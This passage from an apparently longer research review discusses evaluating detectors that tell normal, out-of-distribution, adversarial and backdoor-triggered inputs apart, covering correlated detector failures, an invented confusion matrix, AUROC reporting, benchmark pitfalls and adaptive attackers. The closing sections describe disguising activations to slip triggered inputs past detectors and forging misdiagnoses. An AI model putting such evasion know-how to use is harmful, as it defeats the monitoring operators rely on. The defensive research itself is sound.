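Even at ρ = 0.1, the operator has to examine nearly three times as many inputs to find the same attacks. Fog in pictures of ships could cause this dependence. If fog moves a picture's activations away from the normal ones and also brings the picture closer to the decision boundary, it will make the picture fail both an activation test and a noise test.

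The tests can also miss the same attacks. On average, the first detector misses ten adversarial inputs and one triggered input, and no later step examines them. An attacker who disguises activations might get all ten triggered inputs past the first stage.

Johnston and colleagues provide some evidence on which detectors fail together by comparing AUROCs across the datasets and layers of their "quirky" language models. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector based on nearby activations, and at 0.99 with those of one based on sparse autoencoders. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that estimates how much each attention head affects the output. High correlations mean that detectors do poorly on the same tasks, which isn't quite the same as making errors on the same inputs. Simply combining activations with the estimated effects gave no improvement,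 despite the lower correlation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) had more success with jailbreaks. The scores of a probe inside the language model and a small external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier gave a lower attack success rate than using either alone. Functional attribution might complement activation-based detectors in the same way, because it measures losses, but Keenan and colleagues leave measuring the overlap to future work.

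### How to measure separation

A study of diagnosis should report how often each true kind receives each name. In this invented example, researchers test a sequence on 100 inputs of each kind:

| True kind | Called normal | Called out-of-distribution | Called adversarial | Called triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Out-of-distribution | 15 | 61 | 12 | 12 |
| Adversarial | 4 | 6 | 85 | 5 |
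| Triggered | 5 | 4 | 6 | 85 |

In this test, 85 of the 105 inputs called "triggered" really were (81%), but a deployed model doesn't receive equal numbers of each kind. If the same rates applied to the 58,600 inputs flagged in the earlier example, the operator would call about 2,580 of them "triggered", and only about eight of those (0.3%) would be. The rates in each row can carry over to a deployed system if the inputs are similar, but the share of correct names in a column can't.

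Researchers should also report the AUROC between each pair of input kinds. Normal, adversarial, out-of-distribution and triggered inputs make six pairs, and the three pairs without normal inputs matter most for diagnosis. Jin and colleagues give AUROCs for adversarial and triggered inputs against normal ones, but not against each other.

Roger and colleagues give a good example of how to make such comparisons. They compute AUROC only on real and fake positives, so a detector gets no credit for the easy cases in which a measurement shows that the diamond is gone. They score detectors on a separate validation set with 40% fake positives, four times the share in the untrusted training programs. The higher share doesn't bias AUROC, but it would distort the fraction of alarms that are correct. The equivalent for image classifiers would be to compare adversarial and triggered images that the model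 gives the same label.

Studies should leave some kinds of anomaly out of tuning, because the operator won't have seen every attack in advance. The Gemini study uses short attacks for training, validation and testing, but long-context attacks only for the final test. It reports a separate error rate for each type of traffic, so good results on familiar attacks can't hide failures on new ones. A diagnostic study could likewise withhold a whole family of triggers from tuning. It should also fix every threshold and noise level before running on the test inputs, unlike Keenan and colleagues' main comparison, which used the best threshold for each attack.

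Abad and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 5% of the papers report running time. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments, using each defence's default settings. On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%, networks still assigned triggered pictures to the target class 78% of the time with SCALE-UP and 88% with BaDExpert, averaged over attacks and types of network. For both methods, the AUROCs previously reported on CIFAR-10 were 0.9 or more for many triggers. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that results with default settings probably understate how well several defences work, but an operator who faces an unknown attack may have no basis for choosing better settings.

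Two of their recommendations apply to diagnosis. The first is to test what a defence does when there is no backdoor. One method, AIBD, left clean CIFAR-100 classifiers with an average accuracy of only 3.6%. The corresponding test for a diagnostic sequence is to count how often it reports a trigger in a clean model, where that answer is always wrong. The second recommendation is to repeat each experiment. In ten runs of the same attack, the attack success rate varied considerably for more than half of the defences, although accuracy on clean pictures was mostly stable.

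Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, lists several reasons why even a careful benchmark can mislead. Operators have no labels for untrusted inputs, and researchers have no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism. Difficulty also depends on how far normal inputs differ from the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues accidentally created an extreme case of this difference. In their science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test examples. On Mistral, the best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.642 on these questions. City populations had a similar reversal, yet the best detector reached 0.987, so the shift doesn't fully explain the low score.

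The labels in a benchmark can be wrong, because researchers who know how they made an input don't always know which mechanism the model used to process it. For example, a reader of Jenner's post suggests searching for a prompt that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum. If the correct answer happens to be 170, nobody can be sure whether the prompt or ordinary arithmetic produced it.

Inputs that belong to two kinds at once are also hard to score. If an out-of-distribution image of a kite carries a backdoor trigger, a table that allows only one name per input would mark one of the two correct names wrong. Researchers could record separately whether someone searched for a change that would fool the model, whether the input came from a new source, and whether removing the backdoor changes the output, then score each answer on its own.

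The hardest test is an attacker who knows the diagnostic sequence. Only about 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. Jenner suggests training models to evade a detector and searching for inputs that get past it, but notes that many such tests would be harder than some applications require. The attacker may not need to avoid the alarm, only to cause a wrong diagnosis. Making an adversarial input look like it contains a backdoor trigger could lead the operator to replace a sound model, and making a triggered input look adversarial could lead the operator to train against noise while the backdoor remains.
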